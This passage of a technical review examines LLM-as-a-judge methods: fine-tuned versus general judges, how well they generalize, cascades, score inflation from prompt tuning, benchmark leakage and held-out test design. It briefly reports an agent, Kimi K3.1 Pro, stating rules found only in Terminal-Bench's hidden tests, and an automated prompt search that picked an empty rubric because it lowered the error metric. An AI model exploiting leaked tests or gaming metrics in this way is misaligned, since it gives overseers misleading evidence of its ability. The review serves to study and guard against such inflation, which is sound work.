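Zhu and colleagues report better results for JudgeLM outside its training data, especially for the largest version, which has 33 billion parameters. On PandaLM's test, where 49% of the items belong to categories absent from JudgeLM's own test, JudgeLM-33B agreed with people on 75% of items and JudgeLM-7B on 65%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages labeled for toxicity, JudgeLM-33B was right on 90% of items and GPT-4 on 88%. When checking answers to questions about images against a reference answer, JudgeLM-33B agreed with people on 92% of items, while GPT-4 agreed on 87% with no examples in its prompt and 96% with seven.

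Whether JudgeLM-33B beats GPT-4 on PandaLM's test depends on whose figures one uses. Zhu and colleagues compare 75% for JudgeLM-33B with 66% for GPT-4, but they took the GPT-4 figure from PandaLM's developers. Huang and colleagues measured 76% for a later version of GPT-4. They also measured PandaLM-7B about 10 points higher than its developers had, so their set-up must have differed from the developers' in more than the version of GPT-4.

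Differences in model size and task may explain why the two papers reach different conclusions. Huang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM, while Zhu and colleagues got their best results from a version almost five times as large. JudgeLM also did best on tasks close to its training, such as choosing between two short answers or comparing an answer with a reference. On the hard chat questions of RewardBench, which resemble the misleading pairs in LLMBar, JudgeLM-7B scored 56%, little better than guessing.

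### How long does a fine-tuned judge last?

A fine-tuned judge is trained on answers from chatbots that exist when its developer collects the data. Singh and colleagues tested the "shelf life" of such judges, meaning how well they handle answers from later chatbots.

The study divided open models into two groups. The weak models, mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the strong ones solved 42% to 50%. For each problem, the study paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model had written which answer. It then trained some judges on the weak models' answers and others on the strong models' answers to the same problems, using about 70,000 pairs in each case. GPT-4o supplied the model judgments.

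The study used three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) and three training methods: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), and both at once. That gives nine judges trained on weak answers and nine trained on strong ones. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

Let acc(weak, strong) be the accuracy of a judge trained on weak models' answers and tested on strong models' answers, and likewise for the other combinations. The table gives the paper's measures in percentage points, calculated from its raw scores. Every row except the last uses problems the judges had not seen in training.

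| Measure | Definition | Range on mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | acc(weak, strong) − acc(weak, weak) | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 |
| Refresh advantage | acc(strong, strong) − acc(weak, strong) | +0.3 to +7.6 | +4.1 |
| Backward compatibility | acc(strong, weak) − acc(weak, weak) | −3.3 to +2.1 | −1.1 |
| Compatibility shift | acc(strong, weak) − acc(strong, strong) | −3.4 to +1.9 | −1.6 |
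| Question generalization | accuracy on new problems − accuracy on training problems | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.9 |

All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by an average of 3.6 points. The three base models, before any fine-tuning, also did worse, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, with an average of 3.5. Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges struggle with newer models, but the strong models' answers were evidently harder to judge even without fine-tuning, perhaps because their mistakes were less obvious.

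In a typical case, training Mistral-24B with DPO on answers from weak models raised its accuracy on such answers from 41% to 69%. Its accuracy on answers from newer, stronger chatbots rose from 38% to 65%, so nearly all of the benefit carried over.

The refresh advantage is better evidence that a judge goes out of date, because it compares two judges on the same answers. Retraining on strong models' answers helped every judge. The gain was small with supervised fine-tuning alone (0.3 to 2.0 points) and larger with the two methods that use DPO (4.0 to 7.6 points). According to the paper's text, the 7.6-point gain came from Mistral-24B with DPO, but the paper's raw scores show that it came from Ministral-8B with supervised fine-tuning and DPO combined.

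A team that retrains its judge may still need to score older chatbots, perhaps to compare them with new ones. The retrained judges lost only 1.1 points on average on weak models' answers, and three of the nine improved. A judge trained on recent answers can therefore usually replace the old one for scoring both old and new chatbots. However, replacing the judge can move every chatbot's score by a point or two, so the team should rescore the old answers too.

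Each test contained about 2,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points. Many of the individual differences are too small to interpret, and only the overall pattern is reliable.

### Updating the judge, and new questions

Instead of retraining from scratch, a team can continue training the old judge on new answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with the three DPO judges. On strong models' answers to new problems, the judges given further training still scored 3.7 to 4.3 points below the retrained ones. Llama-3.1-8B improved on its old version by 3.3 points, but the other two improved by only 0.0 and 0.7. Singh and colleagues report that for those two, further training removed almost all of the advantage of retraining, but the raw scores don't support this. These results are a weak reason to prefer further training, though it was much shorter than retraining and a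 longer run might do better.

The largest losses came from new problems. The study gave each judge new answers to two sets of problems, one from its training data and one from outside it. Mistral-24B with both training methods scored 81% on the familiar problems and 71% on the new ones. The untuned models scored about the same on both sets, so the familiar problems were no easier, and the gap must come from training. The judges had probably learned something about the solutions to particular problems, which helped them check any answer to those problems.

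If a team validates a fine-tuned judge on a benchmark that shares questions with the judge's training data, the measured accuracy can be 10 points too high for a pool of new questions, even if all the answers are new. Judges trained with supervised fine-tuning alone had smaller gaps in most cases, but they were also much less accurate.

The same experiments gave smaller differences on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam questions in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen. Judges trained on weak models' answers lost at most 1.8 points on strong models' answers, retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points, and judges lost 1.1 to 4.5 points on new questions. How quickly a judge goes out of date therefore depends on the subject. Neither set of experiments tested judges on a different subject or task from the one they were trained on, the kind of change that early judges had failed to handle.

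### Cost, privacy and a fixed version

Fine-tuned judges can be cheap to run. JudgeLM-7B scored 5,000 pairs of answers in 3 minutes on eight A100 processors. It writes its scores first, so a user can stop it before it explains them. With explanations, the same job took 50 minutes. The main expense was the training data, since Zhu and colleagues spent about $4,000 on GPT-4's judgments. A team that retrains its judge for each generation of chatbots has to pay for new judgments each time.

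An open model on the team's own computers also keeps users' conversations private and, unlike a commercial judge, doesn't change unless the team changes it, whether the team fine-tunes the model or only prompts it. *SLMJury* (2026) used eight benchmarks to test 16 small judges that had no judge-specific training. The best, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the correct labels on almost 90% of items. Many teams could therefore have a private and inexpensive judge without training one.

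Fine-tuning can also make verdicts more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares fine-tuned judges with their base models. For one model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning reduced an index of unstable verdicts from 0.53 to 0.25. Consistency makes a judge easier to work with but doesn't make it accurate, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is also consistent.

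### Stories and medical answers

Fine-tuning a judge makes the most sense in a field where general-purpose judges do poorly and good labels are plentiful. Fiction is one candidate, because it has no answer key and tastes differ between audiences. Fein and colleagues trained judges on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories and tested them on 2,480 later pairs. The best trained judges chose the story with more upvotes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ten general-purpose models prompted to do the same task. Training a judge to write an explanation before its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%.

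They then tested whether the advantage extended to stories written by models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a fine-tuned judge picked the best and worst story for each prompt. In an online study with 46 readers, people preferred the story the judge picked as best 57% of the time and the one it picked as worst 41% of the time. As a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

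The fine-tuned judge kept its lead over the general one on new material, but 57% accuracy is modest for choosing between the best and worst of 64 stories. The fall from 78% partly reflects a change in the labels, since upvotes combine many people's opinions, while the 57% figure is based on individual readers, who often disagree. The result is also imprecise because there were only 40 prompts. Even so, a team that expected 78% accuracy from this judge on model-written stories would have been badly misled.

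de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to judge medical answers. They made pairs of better and worse answers automatically, for example by changing a number in a clinical calculation or removing a detail from a summary of a drug trial, so that a formula could determine which answer was better. One version learned from judgments by Claude Opus 4.6 and then from reinforcement learning.

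This version judged 81% of about 3,000 held-out pairs correctly. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 75% to 84% on calculations and trial details, but by only 2 points on multiple-choice exam questions. The fine-tuned judge matched or beat the large general-purpose judges on two of the five tasks, but they were more accurate on average and clearly ahead on exam questions. The held-out pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, which should have favoured the fine-tuned judge. The mistakes in real medical answers may also differ from these artificial ones, so its accuracy in practice could be lower.

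### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has had mixed results in helping judges carry over to new data. Many researchers expect it to produce skills that carry over better because it doesn't make the judge copy a teacher's text.

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges of images and tested them on MJ-Bench, which was not in their training data. The test involves choosing between two images, a format that was new to the judges. The judge trained with supervised fine-tuning did badly, even though it had trained on equivalent tasks in other formats. The judge trained with reinforcement learning handled the new format. It scored 82% on safety, compared with 73% for an off-the-shelf model not trained as a judge, but it had almost no advantage in judging whether an image matches its description (61% compared with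 59%).

*OpenReward* (2025) reports that its judge, trained on only 27,000 examples, clearly outperformed two other fine-tuned judges on benchmarks outside its training data. Some of its advantage may come from the evidence it looks up before deciding, and a general-purpose judge could use the same search tool.

*JudgePanel* (2026) finds no consistent advantage for specialised judges over general-purpose models across four benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B, with only a prompt, beat DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a smaller model with both supervised training and reinforcement learning, by 3 to 7 points on all four. However, the paper's own fine-tuned judge had the best average rank at about a fifth of the size of the 70-billion-parameter models, so specialised training can work across benchmarks.

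*JudgePanel* also found that judges trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse than similar-sized judges with supervised training. In de Oliveira and colleagues' medical experiments, reinforcement learning alone made the judge 6 points less accurate than the untuned model, while supervised training followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results. Small models seem to need supervised training before reinforcement learning.

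Supervised training can also carry over to new data. *CODA* (2025) fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on 4,700 judgments of agents that operate computers, keeping only judgments that matched verified results. On two benchmarks outside the training data, fine-tuning increased the share of accepted runs that had succeeded. Combining the fine-tuned model with the untuned one increased that share further.

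Research on other tasks gives no reason to assume that reinforcement learning solves the problem. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and knowledge questions carried over to other subjects only to a limited degree. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the popular claim that supervised training memorises and reinforcement learning generalises is based on studies with very different training conditions. For judges, the variety of the training data and the strength of the base model may matter as much as the training method.

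### Sending uncertain items to a stronger judge

A team can also combine the two kinds of judge in a cascade. The fine-tuned judge scores every item, and the items it is least confident about go to a stronger general-purpose judge.

Huang and colleagues measured a fine-tuned judge's confidence from the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. The judge is less confident when the probability is spread over many words than when nearly all of it is on one. They calculated the entropy, the standard measure of this spread (the sum of −p × log p over all possible words), for each word of the verdict and took the average. They then subtracted the untuned base model's entropy on the same text to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning. GPT-4 judged the half of the items on which the fine-tuned judge was least confident.

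| Test | JudgeLM-7B alone | Cascade | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench, on safety | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| JudgeLM's test | 82% | 85% | 84% |
| PandaLM's test | 68% | 75% | 76% |
| Auto-J's test | 45% | 54% | 57% |

The cascade came close to GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM-7B was right on 80% of the half it was confident about. The published figures imply that on the other half, JudgeLM-7B was right on about 57% of the items and GPT-4 on about 70%. Using GPT-4's verdicts for that half therefore raised accuracy there by about 14 points, or 7 points overall. Using GPT-4 on the confident half too would have added almost nothing, because it would have been right on about 81% of those items.

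JudgeLM's own test is less convincing evidence because GPT-4 supplied the labels. Subtracting the base model's entropy also made little difference for JudgeLM, since plain entropy picked out the reliable verdicts about equally well.

A cascade can't correct mistakes that the fine-tuned judge makes confidently. On Auto-J's test, JudgeLM was right on only 56% of the items it was most confident about. Huang and colleagues didn't report the cascade's results on MT-Bench or LLMBar, where the judges had done worst. A judge that has learned to prefer polished answers may confidently choose one that is wrong. A team can check for this by labeling some of the items the fine-tuned judge would keep. It should also measure sensitivity and specificity for the cascade as a whole, since they will differ from those of either judge alone.

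### Choosing between them

General-purpose judges have weak areas too. In *SLMJury*, the best small general-purpose models were right on 92% to 97% of mathematics items but only 76% to 80% of items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 73% on Reddit stories to chance on model-written ones, and Llama 3.3 70B's also varied widely between benchmarks. Broad training makes a sharp drop in accuracy on a new format less likely, but a high score in one domain doesn't guarantee a high score in another.

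The choice should therefore rest on how accurate both judges are on the team's own pool. The team runs both on the same random, labelled sample from that pool, excluding any questions in the fine-tuned judge's training data. It should use the cheaper judge unless the other is clearly more accurate and the difference is worth the extra cost. That cost includes collecting judgments and retraining as well as producing each verdict.

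Suppose the general-purpose judge is right on 176 of 200 answers and the fine-tuned one on 168, a difference of 4 percentage points. If the general-purpose judge alone is right on b answers, the fine-tuned judge alone on c, and n is the number of labels, then the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 18 and c = 10, the margin is about 5 points, so the fine-tuned judge could be anywhere from 9 points worse than the general-purpose one to 1 point better. A team that could tolerate a 9-point loss can already choose the fine-tuned judge if it is cheaper. A team that cannot tolerate that loss can narrow the range by labelling more of the judges' disagreements, as in the choice between judges A and B.

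## How does tuning a judge on its benchmark inflate its score?

A team that tries twenty cut-offs and keeps the best one, as in the earlier example, gets a score that is partly due to luck. The same happens when it chooses among prompts, rubrics or models. How much this inflates the score depends on how many versions the team tries, how many labels it has and how often the versions make the same mistakes.

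### The best of 50 equally good prompts

Suppose a team writes 50 versions of its judge's prompt, and each version would agree with people on exactly 80% of the pool. The team tests all 50 on the same 100 labelled answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores vary by chance around 80%, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 80 + 2.25 × 4 = 89% on the labelled answers, even though it would still agree with people on only 80% of the pool.

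| Versions tried | Expected best score on 100 labels | Expected best score on 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 86% | 82% |
| 50 | 89% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 84% |

The number of labels affects the inflation more than the number of judge versions does. But versions multiply quickly, and five prompts, five cut-offs and two models make 50 combinations.

The table assumes that the versions make independent mistakes, which real prompts for one model don't. If most versions misjudge the same difficult answers, those answers lower all the scores together and give no version an advantage. Only the answers on which the versions differ can produce a lucky winner. If d is the share of answers on which any two versions give different pass/fail verdicts, and n is the number of labels, the expected inflation for 50 versions is about

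2.25 × √(d / 2n).

If the versions make independent mistakes, the share of answers on which two of them disagree, d, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, which gives the 9 points above. If the versions differ by only a few words and disagree on 6% of answers, the inflation on 100 labels is about 4 points, and the winner should score 84%. A team can measure d without any labels. Neighbouring cut-offs on the same score give nearly identical verdicts, so trying twenty of them inflates the result much less than trying twenty different models.

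Usually some versions really are better than others, so choosing the top scorer brings some real improvement, but less than its score suggests. Suppose the versions' true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and their mistakes are otherwise independent. The top-scoring version on 100 labels would score about 90% but have a true accuracy of about 82%. With 1,000 labels, the top-scoring version would score 85% and have a true accuracy of 84%.

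The team has to count every version it tried, including those it discarded early. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, note that if a team tests many equally good candidates and keeps only a few, the amount of luck in the survivors' scores depends on how many it tested. Their method is an automated search in which one model criticises a prompt, another rewrites it, and the best-scoring versions start the next round. Later versions therefore depend on the luck of earlier ones, which makes the inflation harder to bound. With 500 labels, they calculate a 95% margin of 6 points for a single prompt and 10 points for about 1,000 prompts written in advance. For a search that uses earlier scores to produce later prompts, the only margin they can prove is more than 24 points, which they admit is too wide to be useful.

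Acharya and colleagues also measured the inflation in one set of runs, where the prompt told a model to rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9% on the labels that the search used to choose prompts, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on separate test labels. They acknowledge that nearly all of the apparent gain came from selecting prompts that happened to fit noise in the search labels.

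### Three routes to an inflated score

Selection is one of three ways in which a judge's benchmark score can come to exceed its accuracy elsewhere, and each leaves different evidence.

| Route | What raises the score | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on the same labels | Luck on the items used to choose a prompt, model or cut-off | A lower score on new labelled items from the same source; a record of how many versions the team tried |
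| Training data that overlap the benchmark | Memory of particular questions, answers or labels | Matching text in the training data; a model that can write out test items from memory; a higher score on overlapping items than on similar ones |
| Learning the benchmark's format or labellers | Habits that suit all of the benchmark's items | A lower score in another format or with other labellers, although new items from the same source show no drop |

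If a judge's training data overlaps with its benchmark, testing it on new answers to the same questions may not reveal the inflated score. Singh and colleagues' fine-tuned judges kept an advantage on questions from their training data even when the answers were new.

A judge that has adapted to the benchmark's format or labellers is harder to catch, because a held-out part of the benchmark has the same format and labellers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an extreme example, in which a system automatically rewrote the prompt of a code-quality judge. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any scores, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because the reference scores were closer to 3 than to the judge's frequent 4s and 5s. The system therefore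 selected the empty rubric, and a person found the mistake in an audit. Testing on new code scored by the same reviewers would probably also have shown an improvement, since their scores would again have averaged about 3.

### Skywork-Reward and the overlap with RewardBench

The best-documented case of possible overlap between a judge's training data and its benchmark involves the first RewardBench. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 pairs of answers, and the larger one ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. The benchmark's developers then told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Most of these prompts came from a dataset that Llama 3.1 405B had generated, and the developers suspected that the model had been trained on them.

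A script that looks for shared sequences of 7 to 13 words matched 5,402 training prompts to 673 of RewardBench's prompts. Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the main source of the overlap and retrained both models.

| | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Matching training prompts | 5,402 | 445 |
| RewardBench prompts with a match | 673 | 460 |
| Score of the 8-billion-parameter model | 92.5 | 93.1 |
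| Score of the 27-billion-parameter model | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Neither overall score fell. The smaller model did slightly worse on ordinary chat and the larger one on difficult chat, but both improved on safety and reasoning. So the matching pairs had not put the models at the top of the leaderboard. Preference 700K, another dataset with about 700,000 pairs, had 15,349 matching prompts, but the same two base models scored only 86.9 and 88.1 after training on it. More overlapping prompts didn't guarantee a higher score, although the two datasets also differed in quality.

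The original scores may still have been inflated despite this result. Cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but two thirds of the affected RewardBench prompts still had a match. Liu and colleagues report that removing every remaining match made virtually no difference, but they give no scores for that run. The script also compares only prompts, so it flags training pairs with the same prompt but different answers, which may teach the model little about the test pair, and misses reworded prompts with the same answers.

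The retraining changed more than the data, because it stopped when results on a small validation set were best. The gains of 0.5 and 0.6 points are also smaller than the sampling margin of roughly 1 point on a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs, so they are weak evidence that the overlapping pairs were harmful. A more direct test would compare each model's accuracy on the 673 matched prompts with its accuracy on the rest, before and after cleaning.

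Removing overlapping prompts doesn't correct for choosing a training objective by its benchmark score. Liu and colleagues compared eight training objectives on RewardBench and recommended the one that scored highest. They scored 96.8 after filtering the training data further, but they didn't release that model, and wrote that it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward model.

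### How common leaks have become

Test items now appear in the training data of some widely available models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. The study gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out more questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The study counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which had appeared in its input.

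| Model | HumanEval (coding) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | OpenBookQA (science questions) | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9% | 1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 7% | 5% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 74% | 4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96% | 80% | 85% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

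The first three columns of figures give the share of each test that leaked. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base drops from first to last when its leaked items count as wrong. This adjustment is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of those items without seeing them beforehand. The method can also miss leaks, since a model may remember an item without being able to reproduce it word for word.

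The models differ too much for general statements about leakage to be of much use, and testing four models once can't show that the problem is getting worse. The evidence for a trend comes from comparing two versions of one assistant on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules while working that appeared only in the hidden tests. The earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1. An automatic judge counted these cases.

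None of the 20 benchmarks tests judges, so the study can't show how often human verdicts on answers have leaked. It still matters for judges, because developers often fine-tune them from public base models and take validation questions from public tests. A judge that has memorized the answers to GSM8K could mark solutions to those problems correctly without checking the reasoning. Its accuracy on them would overstate how well it judges new mathematics.

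### Six rounds of tuning on 54 repositories

Reported improvements in judge prompts are often measured on the same labels used for tuning. In Wahi's main tuning experiment, a judge rated the quality of 54 software repositories from 1 to 5. Each round of tuning compared the judge's scores with the reference scores, analysed the mismatches and changed the prompt. The published percentages correspond to these counts.

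| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for one type of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another type of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi calls the last change the only reliable gain and reports it as 9.3 percentage points. Matches rose from 23 to 28 out of 54 repositories, which is only three more than with the original rubric. Even if the change had corrected five scores and spoiled none, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The average error also fell, which makes a real improvement more plausible. But all six rounds used the same 54 repositories, so neither result was checked against labels that hadn't been used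 for tuning.

Giving the reasons first doesn't always help. It tended to lower accuracy in experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues.

The gap was larger in an attempt that used fewer items for tuning. A prompt tuned on 15 repositories matched their scores 80% of the time, but only 52% of the time on all 54. If the 54 include the 15, as they appear to, the rate on the other 39 was about 41%. Overfitting probably explains much of this gap, but the labels also came from different sources. Senior engineers scored the 15 repositories, while a model tuned to imitate those engineers scored the other 39. The 80% is also very uncertain because it is based on only 15 items, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 93%.

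### Twenty items for tuning and ten for testing

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) set some labels aside for testing. Five experts scored an agent's answers to 30 questions on four criteria. The team drew worked examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of the questions and tested the new prompt on the other 10. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a measure where the team gave half credit for a score one step away from the human one.

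The ten questions have four scores each, so that gain amounts to five scores moving one step closer to the experts' majority. The ten questions were also not fully held out, because the team had already used all 30 to choose Gemini 3.1 Pro over three other models. This matters more for the final 0.86 than for the gain, since both versions of the prompt used the chosen model.

The 30 questions also resemble each other, because they all came from a set of 100 made up of 20 original questions and four rewordings of each, with different molecules filled in. If the team had drawn and split the 30 questions at random, about six of the ten test questions would have had another version among the 20 used for tuning. The test shows that the examples may help with similar requests to the same agent, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

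The ten test questions may also have been unusual. Across all 30 questions, the untuned judge differed from the experts' majority on only 16 of 120 scores, always by one step, which would give an agreement of 0.93. Agreement on the ten test questions was 0.80, so either all 16 differences fell among them or the two analyses scored the judge differently.

### A rubric search on HelpSteer2

Acharya and colleagues also applied their search to judges' rubrics, using HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on five qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The rank correlation between the judges' ratings and the human ratings, averaged over six judge models, rose from 0.555 to 0.674. They measured both figures on the 400 items they had used to choose between rubrics, so the higher figure does not come from held-out labels. For most of their other tasks, they report results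 on a separate test set.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The study also tested picking the best of up to 15 rewrites using the same 400 items, without criticism or further rounds. The winners averaged between 0.476 and 0.546, below the original rubric, and trying more rewrites didn't steadily raise the result. If selection alone could add 0.12, some of that gain should have appeared here. However, the full search considered more versions, so luck contributed more to its results than to these.

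Tuning may also have fitted the winning rubric to HelpSteer2's raters. The rubric instructed the judge to give at least a 4 unless it could name a clearly wrong factual claim central to the answer. This presumably corrected judges that were stricter than these raters. The same instruction could make the judge too lenient for a company whose raters are stricter, and testing on a held-out part of HelpSteer2 wouldn't reveal that.

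### What remained on held-out tasks

In studies that kept a separate test set, some of the gains survived. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, evolved a rubric for judging whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, using labels from a program that checked the outcome. On the 26 items used to choose the rubric, the judge's correct verdicts rose from 17 to 20. On different tasks, the new rubric and a generic one led to different verdicts on only three runs. The verdicts from the new rubric were correct on all three, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.248).

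All three were failed runs that the generic judge had passed. The share of failed runs that the judge passed fell by one third, from 17.3% to 11.5%, though Quinn and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly half. They argue that passing a failed run is the error that matters most because it lets a broken agent into use. That is a good reason to report this error separately, but the evidence for an improvement is still only three runs.

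A larger test had a clearer result, though it tuned an agent's prompts rather than a judge's. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) searched for better prompts on 24 tasks, then tested the best one on 500 tasks about other topics. The average score on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. The paper attributes the difference to selecting prompts on a small sample with a noisy judge.

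The gain from tuning a rubric can also carry over to new items without bringing the judge's scores closer to people's. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to make five judges agree more by having an editor model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which the judges disagreed most. They used human labels only in the final test. On new summaries of news articles, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges' correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. Agreement with people didn't clearly improve on medical conversations or ordinary dialogue either.

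None of these studies tuned a judge's prompt on one human-labelled dataset and then measured its agreement with people on another. The closest is *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which tested a tuned prompt on five more translation language pairs, but measured how well the judge resisted manipulation. We therefore don't know whether tuned prompts lose as much on a new dataset as the early fine-tuned judges did.

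## How can a judge be tuned without overfitting?

A team can tune a judge as much as it likes and still report an accurate figure if it keeps some labels, called the sealed test set, out of every tuning decision and uses them only once, at the end. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends separate labels for exploring prompts, selecting one and evaluating it. A team with 600 labelled answers from the pool could proceed as follows.

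1. Group the answers by query, then divide the groups at random into parts of about 100, 200 and 300 answers. Give the labels of the 300 to someone who isn't working on the judge.
2. Write the judge's prompt using the 100. The team can read every mistake and revise as often as it wants. If it fine-tunes the judge, the training labels belong in this part too.
3. Stop writing and list every candidate, including each cut-off and each model. Score them all on the 200 and keep the best.
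4. Freeze that judge, run it once on the 300, and report the result even if it is disappointing.
5. If the result leads to further changes, treat the 300 as tuning data from then on and collect new labels for the next final figure.

The sealed part is the largest because its size determines the margin of error on the final figure. At 85% agreement, that margin is about 4 points either way. Holding this part back lowers the judge's accuracy only slightly. In the previous section's example of 50 prompts whose true accuracies vary around 80% by 2 points, choosing a prompt with 200 labels gives a judge with a true accuracy of about 82.6%, compared with about 83.4% when choosing with all 500 labels that remain after step 2.

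### Which answers must stay together

All answers to one query must go in the same part of the data split. Suppose the judge wrongly passes an answer about a tax deadline, and the team adds the correct deadline to the prompt. The new prompt will do better on the other answers to that query. If some of those answers are in the test set, agreement on the test set will rise even though the judge is no better at other queries. For the same reason, reworded versions of a query belong in the same part, as do both orderings of a pair of answers.

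Labels on several answers to one query give less information than the same number of labels on different queries. With four answers per query and the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the margin of error from the 300 sealed labels grows from 4 points to 5. Labelling one answer to each of 300 queries avoids this.

Splitting by query tests the judge on new queries of the same kinds, answered by the same chatbots. If the judge will face new subjects, the team should hold out a whole domain, tune on the others, and repeat with each domain in turn. Afrin and Shihab tested their predictions of calibration error this way. Predictions based on the accuracy gap alone had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the measured error for held-out judges, but only 0.10 for held-out domains. With eight judges and eight domains, that difference could be chance.

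If the judge will score future chatbots, the team should hold out all the answers from one or more chatbots when tuning it. Published advice is often to rerun the same labelled set after each change to the judge. Fiedler points out that reusing one set of error rates for different chatbots is a separate problem, which rerunning the old set doesn't address.

A team can hold out both queries and chatbots. Suppose six chatbots have each answered the same 100 queries. The team tunes the judge on five chatbots' answers to 50 queries, which gives 250 labels, and tests it on the sixth chatbot's answers to the other 50. The team can't tune on the remaining 300 answers, but it can use 250 of them for comparison, because they are the five familiar chatbots' answers to the test queries. If the judge is right on 85% of those and 65% of the sixth chatbot's test answers, the queries can't explain the drop,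 since they are the same in both sets. With only 50 test answers, though, a 5-point drop could easily be due to chance.

### Nested cross-validation for small sets

When a team has too few labels to split into three parts, nested cross-validation lets it use every label in the final estimate. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes it as a workaround for small datasets where a separate test set isn't feasible.

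Suppose a team has 100 labels and 50 prompts that it wrote without looking at those labels. It divides the labels into five folds of 20, again keeping each query's answers together. It sets the first fold aside, finds the prompt that agrees best with the other 80 labels, and scores that prompt on the 20. It repeats this for each of the other folds and averages the five scores. If all 50 prompts are truly right 80% of the time, the expected average is 80%, whereas the best prompt's score on all 100 labels would be about 89%, as in the previous section.

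The team may pick different prompts in the five rounds, so the average estimates the performance of the whole procedure, which is to test 50 prompts on about 80 labels and keep the best one. The team then picks its final prompt using all 100 labels and reports the cross-validated average for it.

If tuning involves training, each round also needs an inner loop. The team splits the 80 labels into folds, uses them to choose the training settings, and only then tests on the 20. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) used five outer and five inner folds. This nested cross-validation also works for an automatic prompt search, which can start over in each round. It doesn't work for prompts revised by hand, because a person who has read all 100 answers can't forget them between rounds.

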